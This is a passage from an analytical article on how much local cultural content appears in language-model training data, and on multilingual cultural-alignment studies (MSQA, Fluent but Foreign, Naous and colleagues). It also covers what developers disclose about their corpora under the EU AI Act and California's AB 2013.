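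Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from pretraining to instructions, preferences and finally reasoning, but the overall share rises from 12% in Dolci to 18% in UltraFeedback. The decline is more regular within subject areas. The share falls between these two datasets in seven of the eleven areas, including the humanities (from 49% to 36%) and law (from 21% to 15%). UltraFeedback still has the higher overall share because mathematics makes up only 4% of it, compared with 42% of Dolci.

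Dolci's emphasis on mathematics, code and science accounts for an estimated 14 to 30 points of the 53-point fall in cultural content, from 65% in CulturaX to 12% in Dolci. The rest comes from prompts being less cultural than web pages on the same subject. This estimate uses the figures for each subject area. If Dolci kept its mix of subjects but each subject were as cultural as it is in CulturaX, about 35% of Dolci would be cultural, which is 30 points below CulturaX. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own rates within them, about 26% would be cultural, which is 14 points above its actual share.

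The method may explain much of that remaining part. For CulturaX, the model tagged whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens, but for the other datasets it tagged only the prompts. A long article about mortgages is more likely to mention a country's customs or currency than a one-line question on the same topic. The datasets also come from different teams, so the table doesn't show the training stages of a single model.

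Users' conversations are a fairer comparison because the researchers tagged only what the users wrote. Of these conversations, 24% were cultural, compared with about 12% of the prompts in Dolci. Dolci's true share is probably lower, since the researchers left out some of its programming data before tagging.

Many of these cultural items contain less culture than the label suggests. The tagging instructions gave a request to translate a book passage from Russian to Korean as an example of general culture, and the model tagged 95% of translation requests as cultural. Translation requests make up more than a quarter of the cultural items in the three post-training sets and ShareLM combined. A request in Dolci for a Brazilian Portuguese version of a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" counted as cultural content about Brazil.

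Developers have a reason to prefer text with little local content. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon (2026) rated 14 million web documents on a scale from "highly localized", such as restaurant reviews and festival descriptions, to "completely universal", such as mathematics. Models trained only on the universal documents got better at mathematics and programming but slightly worse on a broad test of knowledge that includes law and regional history. The experiments mainly used English text. For other languages, the researchers suggest using the scale instead to find and keep local knowledge that English sources lack.

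A low share of cultural text in post-training would do little harm if models kept what they had learned earlier. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much a model forgets. There is some evidence of a loss at this stage. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found that instruction training halved the spread of answers from models imitating survey respondents in twelve countries. But a shortage of cultural data may not be the only cause. *PLURAL* (2026) trained models on data with clear differences between countries, and the models still kept only part of those differences.

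### Does training on cultural items help?

Sahu and colleagues tried two ways of using the tags. Both started from 50,000 English prompts from Dolci, which the researchers had translated into 66 other languages to make 3.1 million items.

In the first experiment, they further trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model that had already been through post-training, on only the cultural items, about 15% of the total. In the other, they trained the version that had only been pretrained on all 3.1 million items, with and without tags. The tags gave the subject, task, place, language and kind of culture, and appeared after the prompt and again before the answer. The researchers removed all the tags from half of the prompts and some from the rest, so that the model would learn to answer without them.

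| Model | Social norms (NormAd) | Everyday knowledge (BLEnD) | Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | Mathematics (MGSM) | Academic subjects (Global MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 70.8 | 32.8 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| After more training on cultural items | 71.0 | 32.0 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| Pretrained model, trained on all items | 65.4 | 30.0 | 41.3 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| The same, with tags | 73.4 | 29.0 | 47.3 | 55.1 | 47.2 |

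Training on the cultural items barely changed the results on the three cultural tests and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points. But this is a poor test of what cultural data can do, because the items were translations of probably fewer than 10,000 different English prompts. Many of those prompts may have been translation requests, and translating them into 66 languages added no new cultural content.

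The tags did better, raising the score by 8 points on NormAd, a test of whether a model can judge if someone's behaviour in an everyday scene is acceptable in a given country. But the gain disappeared when the model reasoned step by step before answering, with the tagged version scoring 64.7% and the untagged one 68.6%. With the test in English, tags raised the score by 2.8 points without reasoning and lowered it by 3.7 points with it. Perhaps naming the country and the kind of culture before answering works as a short form of reasoning, which is no longer useful once the model reasons anyway.

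We also can't tell which tags helped, because the researchers added them all at the same time. They ran each experiment only once, so the 1-point loss on BLEnD may be noise. Other models may respond differently. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) reports that, in experiments in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, a method of choosing training data that helped one family of models could harm another.

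The tag experiment only partly supports the subtitle of *The Culture Funnel*, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". The tags added no new text about any culture, yet the model got better at judging norms. That suggests it already had some of the relevant knowledge and needed help using it, which is the view Sahu and colleagues set out to challenge. The BLEnD result fits their argument better, because BLEnD tests knowledge of everyday life in particular countries, and a tag can't supply facts the model never learned.

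### Asking speakers to write

The Aya dataset shows how much the collection method matters. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project in which volunteers wrote prompts and answers in languages they spoke fluently, or corrected existing ones. They produced 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. The organisers encouraged them to write about their own culture, literature, history and region. Volunteers explained how Igbo communities celebrate the new yam harvest, what goes into nasi lemak, and how many nests a pigeon tower in the Iranian town of Meybod has.

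Sahu and colleagues tagged only the original contributions and found that 68% were cultural, compared with 12% in Dolci. The volunteers wrote more about culture because they had been asked to. The difference in length between web pages and prompts can't explain the gap, because prompts were tagged in both cases. The number of languages can't explain it either, because the same classifier found 114 languages in Dolci.

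The project also recorded its writers' country, age range, gender and dialects, which a web crawl can't provide. The 2,997 registered volunteers were not representative of the world's speakers. About 68% were men, more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35, and only 6.6% named a dialect.

Some languages depended on very few people. The median language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did. The Zulu part may be fluent and full of cultural detail, but it contains only what one volunteer chose to write about. Singh and colleagues warn that the French part might cover the history and food of France in detail but contain little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. One of the French examples they print is about an Acadian novelist from Canada, but they don't give a count by country.

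Writing by hand is also slow. Researchers on the same project used templates and machine translation to build a collection of 513 million items, about 2,500 times as many as the volunteers wrote. Cohere calls text from communities the ideal but says it is expensive and hard to collect for every subject, task and place, in its August 2026 summary of the tagging study, *The Culture Funnel* (2026).

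It isn't yet clear how much such text improves a model. Sahu and colleagues did not test whether training on Aya's prompts works better than training on the same number of cultural prompts from Dolci. In *MSQA* (2026), exposure to native and regional French text seemed to improve models' cultural knowledge beyond what general fluency would explain. But those models also differed in design and training, so the text may not be the cause.

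## Do models that handle more languages reflect more cultures?

The amount of web text in a language is a good guide to how well models translate it. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested 53 models on 30 languages. In the translation test, each model translated English sentences into another language and back, and three other language models compared the result with the original. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, so that share accounts for about 74% of the variation between languages (0.86² ≈ 0.74). Because the scale is logarithmic, a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of Common Crawl is associated with about the same improvement as a rise from 1% to 10%. English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, while Fijian and Dzongkha make up 0.0001% each. The smaller languages are catching up as companies release new models.

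Translating a language well is different from knowing its grammar. On a test of detecting grammatical errors in sentences, the best of the same models scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists had picked sentences that were especially hard for current models, so the models would do better on ordinary text.

Neither test requires knowledge of the people who speak the language. A model can translate a sentence about Thanksgiving into good Finnish and still answer incorrectly when asked what Finns celebrate in December. Researchers have to test for culture separately, and they have mostly examined either the opinions in a model's answers or its accuracy on local facts.

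### Do a model's opinions get closer to local ones as its language skills improve?

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models to imagine a researcher who interviews ten representative citizens about a topic, and to summarise each interview. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and never named a country. They covered 35 topics, such as abortion, income equality and whether men make better political leaders than women. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imaginary citizen as for or against.

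This gave the share of imaginary citizens in favour of each topic. The researchers compared it with the share of real people in favour, according to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which cover representative samples of adults in 92 countries. They defined cultural alignment as the rank correlation between the two sets of shares. It is high if the topics with the most support among real Danes also have the most support among the imaginary ones. It does not depend on the overall level of support, so adding 10 points to a model's figure for every topic would not change its score.

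They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They measured each model's skill in a language by averaging its scores on three or four tests in that language.

| Prompt language | Gemma: alignment as skill improves | OpenAI: alignment as skill improves | Models closer to American than to local values |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | rises | rises (0.11, p = 0.04) | 6 of 6 |
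| Portuguese | rises | no clear change (0.089, p = 0.10) | 0 of 6 |
| Danish | rises | no clear change (0.009, p = 0.89) | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | rises | falls (−0.19, p = 0.004) | 5 of 6 |

Rystrøm and colleagues found no consistent relationship between language skill and cultural alignment. Alignment rose with language skill in all four languages for one family of models, and in English for the other. Other researchers often wrongly cite this study as evidence that the two are unrelated. Sahu and colleagues, for example, cite it as finding "no correlation".

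The OpenAI results also vary less than they appear to. The English and Portuguese figures are almost the same, although only the English one is statistically significant. The Dutch decline is based on three models, and two of them, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, averaged nearly the same on the Dutch tests (71.7% and 71.4%). Yet Dutch alignment improved notably only with GPT-4o, so something other than language skill must explain the improvement.

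Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that skill in a language may help a model reflect the culture only up to a certain level. The smallest Gemma model scored 11.5% on a test of Danish idioms, compared with 82% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that barely understands Danish can hardly produce a plausible set of Danish opinions, so improving its Danish is bound to help, but further improvement may make little difference once it is fluent.

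A better predictor of alignment was self-consistency, or how closely a model's answers agreed when the researchers repeated a question in different words. Its coefficient was 0.62. The size of a coefficient depends on the units, so we can't conclude that consistency is six times as important as skill in English. But there is a simple reason to expect a strong effect. When two measurements are noisy, the correlation between them can't on average be higher than about

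√(consistency of the model × consistency of the survey).

Resampled survey answers had a consistency between 0.66 and 0.84, and every model was less consistent than that. If a model's consistency were 0.3 and the survey's 0.75, the correlation between their answers would average at most √(0.3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.47, even if the model's underlying opinions matched the population's exactly. The highest alignment in the study was about 0.4, so some of the apparent gap between models and people may be due to noise.

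Noise doesn't explain why the models leaned towards American values in some languages. For English, the comparison was between the United States and the English-speaking countries as a group. The OpenAI models matched Americans best, while the Gemma models matched Canadians best. In Dutch, the Gemma models leaned less towards the United States as they got larger, and in Portuguese, none of the six models leaned towards it.

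OpenAI and Google released the newest of these models in 2024, so the study can't show whether the same pattern holds today.

### What do newer models know about local culture?

*MSQA*, from July 2026, covers much newer models but tests facts instead of opinions. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages, using local sources such as national libraries, legal databases and folklore websites. The questions cover history, beliefs, customs, expressions and cultural products, and each has one short answer. The researchers put every question to 21 models five times. They scored each model with

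F = 2 × C × A / (C + A),

where C is the share of all questions it answered correctly and A is the share it got right among those it tried to answer. The overall scores ranged from 26.2 to 68.7.

| Model | All languages | English | Chinese | French | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 79.7 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 66.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
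| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 11.3 | 68.9 | 42.0 | 16.9 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro H | 44.3 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 27.6 | 30.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 26.2 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 34.7 | 10.3 | 18.7 |

The Thai questions were easier than average and the Japanese ones harder, so comparing different models in the same language makes more sense than comparing one model's scores across languages. GPT-5.5 scored 11 points higher overall than Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, but 11 points lower in Chinese, a difference that a single multilingual score would not show.

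Claude Opus 4.7's very low scores in Chinese and Thai may instead reflect how often it declined to answer. It declined 38.8% of all questions, far more than any other model. When it did answer, it was right 64.5% of the time, second only to Gemini. It may therefore have known more about China and Thailand than its scores suggest.

Declining to answer is often better, because for most of the models, answers with a stated confidence above 90% were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Nearly half of the wrong answers named the wrong custom, belief or symbol, a kind of mistake that a visitor relying on the model wouldn't notice.

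The researchers attribute the differences between languages to the amount of local text in the training data, which most of the companies keep secret. We can check this roughly using the Common Crawl shares that Burkert and colleagues list for nine of the eleven languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a language's share and a model's score in that language is about zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and about 0.5 for Kimi K2.6, a weaker model. Nine languages is a very small sample, and the questions differ in difficulty. Each of the nine also makes up at least 0.37% of Common Crawl, so the check doesn't cover languages with less text, such as Fijian. But it gives no sign that the best models' local knowledge depends on the amount of text in a language as closely as their translation does.

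The scores are low partly by design, because the researchers tried draft questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao and reviewed those that the models usually got right. This may have put later models from the same families at a disadvantage compared with Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the answers, including its own, but it agreed with human annotators on 98% of a sample of 600.

### How does the corpus affect the answers?

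A model's output is easier to trace to its training data when that data is public. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traced text that OLMo-7B, an open model, generated about food and clothing in 110 cultures. For cultures that appeared often in the training data, the output included more items that the model had memorised in connection with that culture. For some rare cultures, it included none. The model also tended to generate extremely common items whatever the culture. These results cover one fairly small model.

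A large amount of text in a language can still contain little about the people who speak it. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected Arabic tweets in which only an Arab name, dish or place would make sense, such as one about cooking an Arab lunch, and removed that word. They paired Arab words with Western ones and calculated how often a model gave the Western word a higher probability of filling the gap. An ideal model would score close to 0%. The models they tested averaged roughly 40% to 60%, and those trained only on Arabic also scored high.

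Naous and colleagues call this a preference for Western culture. A score near 50% could also mean that the models made little use of the context, since choosing at random would give the same result. Either way, training only on Arabic did not lead the models to consistently favor Arab dishes for an Arab lunch.

To find the source of the problem, the researchers trained simple models that only count sequences of up to four words on six collections of Arabic text. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia favoured Western words most often, followed by those trained on international news and on web pages from OSCAR. The models trained on local news and tweets favoured them least often. The test sentences came from Twitter, which may have given the Twitter model an advantage, but that can't explain the good result for local news. Filters based on Wikipedia, such as some of those used for FineWeb-2,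 could make an Arabic folder more Western.

Scarce text is only part of the problem. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) gave models the same passages in Arabic and English and asked them to pick out a name. The answer was in the passage, so the task required little background knowledge.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
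|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

The model had trouble with Arab places and women's names in Arabic but hardly any in English. For food and drinks, the gap in Arabic was small or reversed.

Naous and Xu counted how often names appeared in mC4 and found that models were most accurate on those that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. Accuracy dropped for names that appeared more than a million times, so scarce text can't be the whole explanation. Many of the most frequent names are also ordinary words. The name of the rice dish makloube is also the Arabic word for "flipped", and the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Western names written in Arabic letters rarely have a second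 meaning.

The counts include every use of a word, so a million appearances of "flipped" might include only a few that refer to the dish. The result shows that ambiguity causes errors, but the training data may still contain too little about the dish.

Ambiguity reduced recognition of local names most when a model stored the whole word as a single token, which happens more often in models with a large Arabic vocabulary. A larger vocabulary for a language makes a model more efficient by letting it process text in fewer tokens, but it can also make the model worse at recognising local names.

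### Does extra training in a local language help?

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) had models answer 30 questions from the World Values Survey as if they were real respondents, using a description of each one. The respondents were 303 Egyptians and 303 Americans, matched by sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The researchers left out answers on which the matched Egyptian and American had agreed.

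For a question with k options in order, such as a scale from "very good" to "very bad", the model earned

1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (k − 1).

With four options, an answer one step away from the person's earned two-thirds of a point. For most other questions, the model earned a point only if its answer matched the person's.

| Model | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
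|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| mT0 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

All four models imitated Americans better than Egyptians. Asking in Arabic brought three models' answers closer to those of Egyptians. The exception was LLaMA-2, which was trained mostly on English.

AceGPT is LLaMA-2 with further training on Arabic and English text, so comparing the two gives some idea of what local training does. The extra training improved the model's match with the Egyptians a little, but worsened its match with the Americans by more. With Arabic prompts, AceGPT was 4.8 points closer to the Egyptians than LLaMA-2 was, while with English prompts it was 9.4 points further from the Americans.

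The results for mT0 fit less well with the idea that a more multilingual model reflects more cultures. It was trained on the most balanced mix of languages, but its average score for Egyptians was the lowest of the four models. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that covering many languages weakened it in each one.

Many companies and governments now want their own models for their languages. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six models made for India with six general-purpose models and found that the models made for India did not reflect Indian culture any better.

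To compare opinions, they used 94 questions from international Pew surveys on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they calculated

tilt = [S(model, India) − S(model, US)] / [1 − S(India, US)],

where S is the similarity of two sets of answers, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the two countries have a similarity of 0.55, and that a model has a similarity of 0.50 to India and 0.60 to the United States. Its tilt is −0.10 / 0.45 ≈ −0.22, or 22% of the way from neutral to fully American. That was the average tilt of Sarvam-M, one of the best Indian models. Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built from, leaned less towards the United States. None of the models leaned significantly towards India.

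Sarvam-M also did worse than Mistral on Indian practices. On 46 questions about Indian culture, accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. On 29 scenes that tested Indian etiquette, it fell from 61% to 35% when the prompt gave only the country. In one scene, a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral labeled this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M labeled it acceptable. Gajendra, an Indian model built from LLaMA-2, fell from 57% to 45% on the culture questions. Only Aryabhatta improved on the culture questions, from 50% to 53%.

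These comparisons may exaggerate the harm from Indian training. The researchers compared each Indian model with a version of the same base model that the original company had trained to follow instructions. If the Indian developers had less money or data for instruction training, their models may do worse on all kinds of questions. Gajendra also fell by 9 points on questions about American culture. The sample is also small, with 29 scenes, so a drop of 26 points amounts to about eight scenes.

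The researchers then asked 115 Indians to write short texts about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone and others with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue.

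### Which explanations does the evidence support?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for these gaps: the training data contains too little local text, much of the text it does contain is translated, developers do most of the later training in English, and the prompts fail to elicit information the models have learned. Each explains some gaps better than others.

Scarce text is the best explanation for missing facts. OLMo-7B named more memorised items for cultures that appeared more often in its training data. CroissantLLM, a small model trained largely on French, correctly answered 11 of *MSQA*'s 84 French questions (13.1%), while a general model of the same size answered 3 (3.6%). These counts are small and the two models differ in other ways, but the result fits the same explanation. Scarcity can't explain why Llama recognised an Arab town in English but missed it in Arabic.

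The effect of translated text is harder to separate from that of text about foreign subjects. Naous and colleagues suggest that machine translation explains why Arabic web pages are so Western. But Arabic Wikipedia and international news were even more Western, and an Egyptian journalist can write about Paris without translating anything. The clearest evidence that translated text contributes to the problem is the Norwegian experiment by Idahl and colleagues, in which ordinary pages taught models more about local idioms than translations did. The Indian models fit this explanation too, because the final training of at least three of them used instructions machine-translated from English.

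The problem can't begin with English-centred post-training, because several of the Arabic models that Naous and colleagues tested had only been pretrained and still gave Western words too high a probability. Post-training may add to the problem, since post-training datasets contain much less cultural content than web text does. Rystrøm and colleagues included Danish and Dutch partly to test this. A model's answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion if they come from pretraining, and American opinion if they come from English post-training. The models split evenly in Danish, and five of the six leaned towards the United States in Dutch, so the test was inconclusive. A better test would post-train one copy of a pretrained model on American conversations in English and another on the same amount of Danish conversations in Danish, then compare the two.

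Poor prompting best explains the default choices. When the researchers told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user, all of its first suggestions were Indian. The model evidently had information about Indian food, even though it had suggested pizza without that prompt. It still described Indian food in the style of a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Naous and colleagues similarly found that most models chose fewer Western words when given a few Arab examples, but adding only the label "Arab" had little effect.

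Better prompts do less for opinions and rare facts. Telling the Indian models to answer as an average Indian, or asking in Hindi, changed their tilt by an average of 0.06 or less. AlKhamissi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason like an anthropologist about a person's background before answering, which raised its score for Egyptians from 48.3 to 51.0. In an additional test with the *MSQA* questions, translating them into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, so the models could answer some questions in English that they couldn't answer in the original language. With web search in the original language, the score was 25.9, which still left about three-quarters of the answers wrong.

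A developer whose model suggests pizza to Indian users can therefore fix much of that with a line in the prompt. If the model gets local history wrong, it probably needs more text by local writers, or a much better search tool. For opinions, the evidence doesn't favour any one cause, and measurement problems in the studies make the causes harder to find.

### Can a survey stand in for a culture?

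A survey covers only a small part of a culture. In one test, *Fluent but Foreign* places countries and models on a map of values based on ten survey questions. On this map, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was under ordinary prompting. But the questions, which cover matters such as the importance of God, leave out humour, manners and most of family life.

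Models also answer surveys differently from people. One Pew question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30% said "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. This counts as leaning towards the United States, but it is far from the spread of answers in either country. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will appear closer to whichever country had a larger share of people choose that answer.

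The same question shows why a higher score isn't always better. To match Indian opinion exactly, a model would have to call military rule very good 30% of the time. Rystrøm and colleagues' topics include homosexuality and whether men should have more right to a job than women, so a model could also score higher by expressing more prejudice. Many users would prefer a model that can accurately describe what people in their country think without expressing those views as its own. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model could instead present a range of views or take on the view that a user asks for. Comparing a model's answers with national averages doesn't test whether it can do either.

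National averages also hide differences within a country. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models better matched people who were richer, better educated, older or male. A model could therefore get closer to the Egyptian average by improving only for wealthy men in Cairo. The studies by Naous and colleagues use even broader categories, Arab and Western. The Arab category includes both Morocco and Oman, though even the Moroccan and Egyptian text in FineWeb-2 differs in its mix of topics.

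The language of the prompt is an even weaker stand-in for culture. A question in Portuguese could come from Lisbon or São Paulo, and Egyptians don't speak the formal Arabic of the survey prompts in daily life. Rystrøm and colleagues used language as the only clue to a user's culture because real users rarely state their nationality. This makes sense for testing what a model does by default, but we learn less about what it could do for a user who gave more information.

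Asking in the local language also mixes up a model's language skill with its knowledge of the culture. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses only English prompts because a model that is weak in a language may give answers that don't reflect what it knows about the culture. But English prompts can't show how the model responds to people who write to it in Arabic. It is safer to ask in both languages and name the country each time, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did. LLaMA-2's answers matched those of Egyptians better in English than in Arabic, probably because its Arabic was poor. Researchers using only Arabic prompts could easily have mistaken this weakness for a lack of knowledge about Egypt.

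## What do developers disclose about their corpora, and what should they add?

When a model does poorly on questions about Thai customs, outsiders usually can't check whether its training data contained much Thai text, because most developers don't publish the figures. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) measured how much developers publish about pretraining by scoring 41 releases from 17 families of downloadable models on 24 yes-or-no items. The items come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University checklist for judging how openly AI companies describe the making, properties and use of their models. Companies' scores on the full index rose in 2024 and fell in 2025.

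The average release met 8.9 of the 24 items. Developers who also publish their training data and code averaged 16.1 items across 14 releases, while those who publish little beyond the finished model averaged 5.2 across 27. Most developers said how much data they had used, but of the 37 releases that did so, only five also met an item on the data's make-up. Across all releases, two met the item on languages and three met the item on domains (kinds of source, such as news, social media or code).

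### Open data without a list of languages

To meet the language item, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1% of the documents, give its share to two significant figures, and explain how it labelled the text. Only Llama 2 and the first set of Falcon models met it, and both belong to the less open group.

None of the 14 more open releases met the item, although anyone can inspect their data. To find out how much Swahili the open model Apertus was trained on, someone would have to download the Swahili text in FineWeb-2, repeat the developers' sampling, do the same for every other source, and add up the results. The sizes of FineWeb-2's folders would be a poor guide, because the developers filtered the large languages much more heavily than the rest. The developers could do this count far more easily and publish it in one table.

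A researcher with enough time and computing power would still rather have the data than a table of language percentages, because the table would repeat the language classifier's mistakes. With the data, they can read a sample and discover that a folder labelled Shona is mostly in other languages.

The 1% threshold also leaves out most languages. Even after Xue and colleagues gave small languages extra weight in mT5's training, Punjabi's share stayed well below 1%, so the developer of such a model could fully satisfy the language item without mentioning Punjabi.

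### How Meta stopped naming Llama's sources

Meta listed the seven sources of the first Llama model's training text and the share from each: Common Crawl 67%, C4 15%, the code site GitHub 4.5%, Wikipedia 4.5%, books 4.5%, scientific papers from arXiv 2.5% and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. Since C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl, 82% of the text came from that archive.

For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares for broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. It also described a classifier for 176 languages but did not give each language's share, so we can't tell whether Hindi made up half of the multilingual text or almost none of it.

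Llama's score fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8. Meta gained the later points for describing filters and hardware, but lost the point for languages that it had earned with Llama 2. The report on the first Llama is still available, but we can't apply its percentages to later models unless Meta confirms that the data stayed the same.

Other developers also became less open. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, and the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. The exact scores are less certain than they look, because ChatGPT drafted them and the two researchers checked the same drafts in turn instead of scoring independently. The audit also leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, whose developers are now legally required to describe their data.

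### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of the model's training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict access to a model, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

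One stated purpose of the summary is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, so that they can respect linguistic and cultural diversity. The form is too vague for that. Developers must describe the languages in the data, especially the EU's official ones, but they don't have to say how much of the data is in each language. They need to describe national or regional characteristics of the whole corpus only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future, a European group that had proposed exact figures for size and composition, criticised this compromise in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

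The rule on websites is stricter but has a large gap. A developer must list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. But the rule covers only sites that the developer crawled or had crawled for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, which the developer only has to name and link to. If a model was trained on our Arabic pie recipe through Common Crawl, its developer would not have to name the recipe site. Developers also don't have to name public datasets that supply no more than 3% of the public text, and that probably exempts most datasets in small languages.

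California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, does not include languages, regions or web domains among the items developers must disclose. The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), lists twelve items, such as the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law calls for a "high-level summary" but does not define the phrase, and it provides no compliance mechanism, as Conventus Law notes. The bill's main sponsor wanted consumers to be able to judge whether they have confidence in a system, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, but a developer could comply fully without telling a Tagalog speaker whether the data includes any Tagalog.

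### Do the published summaries answer these questions?

Developers were slow to publish European summaries of training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026. They found four, along with a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By December there were 80, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker run from Trinity College Dublin. All six had published at least one, but the tracker lists 46 models that seem to need a summary and don't have one.

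OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from September, shows how little a completed form can contain:

| Subject | European form | California law | Summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Description, without shares | No item | "Multilingual, with strong English coverage"; EU and other languages, none named |
| Regions | Description where practicable; geographical characteristics of crawled content | No item | Aims for broad geographic coverage |
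| Websites | Top domains from the developer's own crawl | No item; only sources or owners of datasets | Categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" |
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Filters | Measures against illegal content; general approach to selecting parts of large datasets | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Filters for quality and safety, without amounts removed |

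The summary names Common Crawl but not the snapshots OpenAI used, so nobody can reconstruct the list of websites from the archive. According to the summary, OpenAI also uses models to generate text in languages where data is scarce. This would matter a great deal to speakers of those languages, but OpenAI doesn't say which languages they are or how much text it generates.

OpenAI is typical in this. In August, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most of those that used Common Crawl had not said which version.

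Some smaller developers give more detail. SpeakLeash, the Polish project behind the Bielik model, used an optional comments field to mention Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. Apertus received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness from Blankvoort and colleagues, but failed the language item in Islam and Zaman's audit. The letter grades depend on how well a developer completes the European form, which doesn't require language shares.

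Enforcement may improve disclosure, although it has started with other subjects. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in late August the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary. Its other questions were about security and safety.

### Why do developers hold back?

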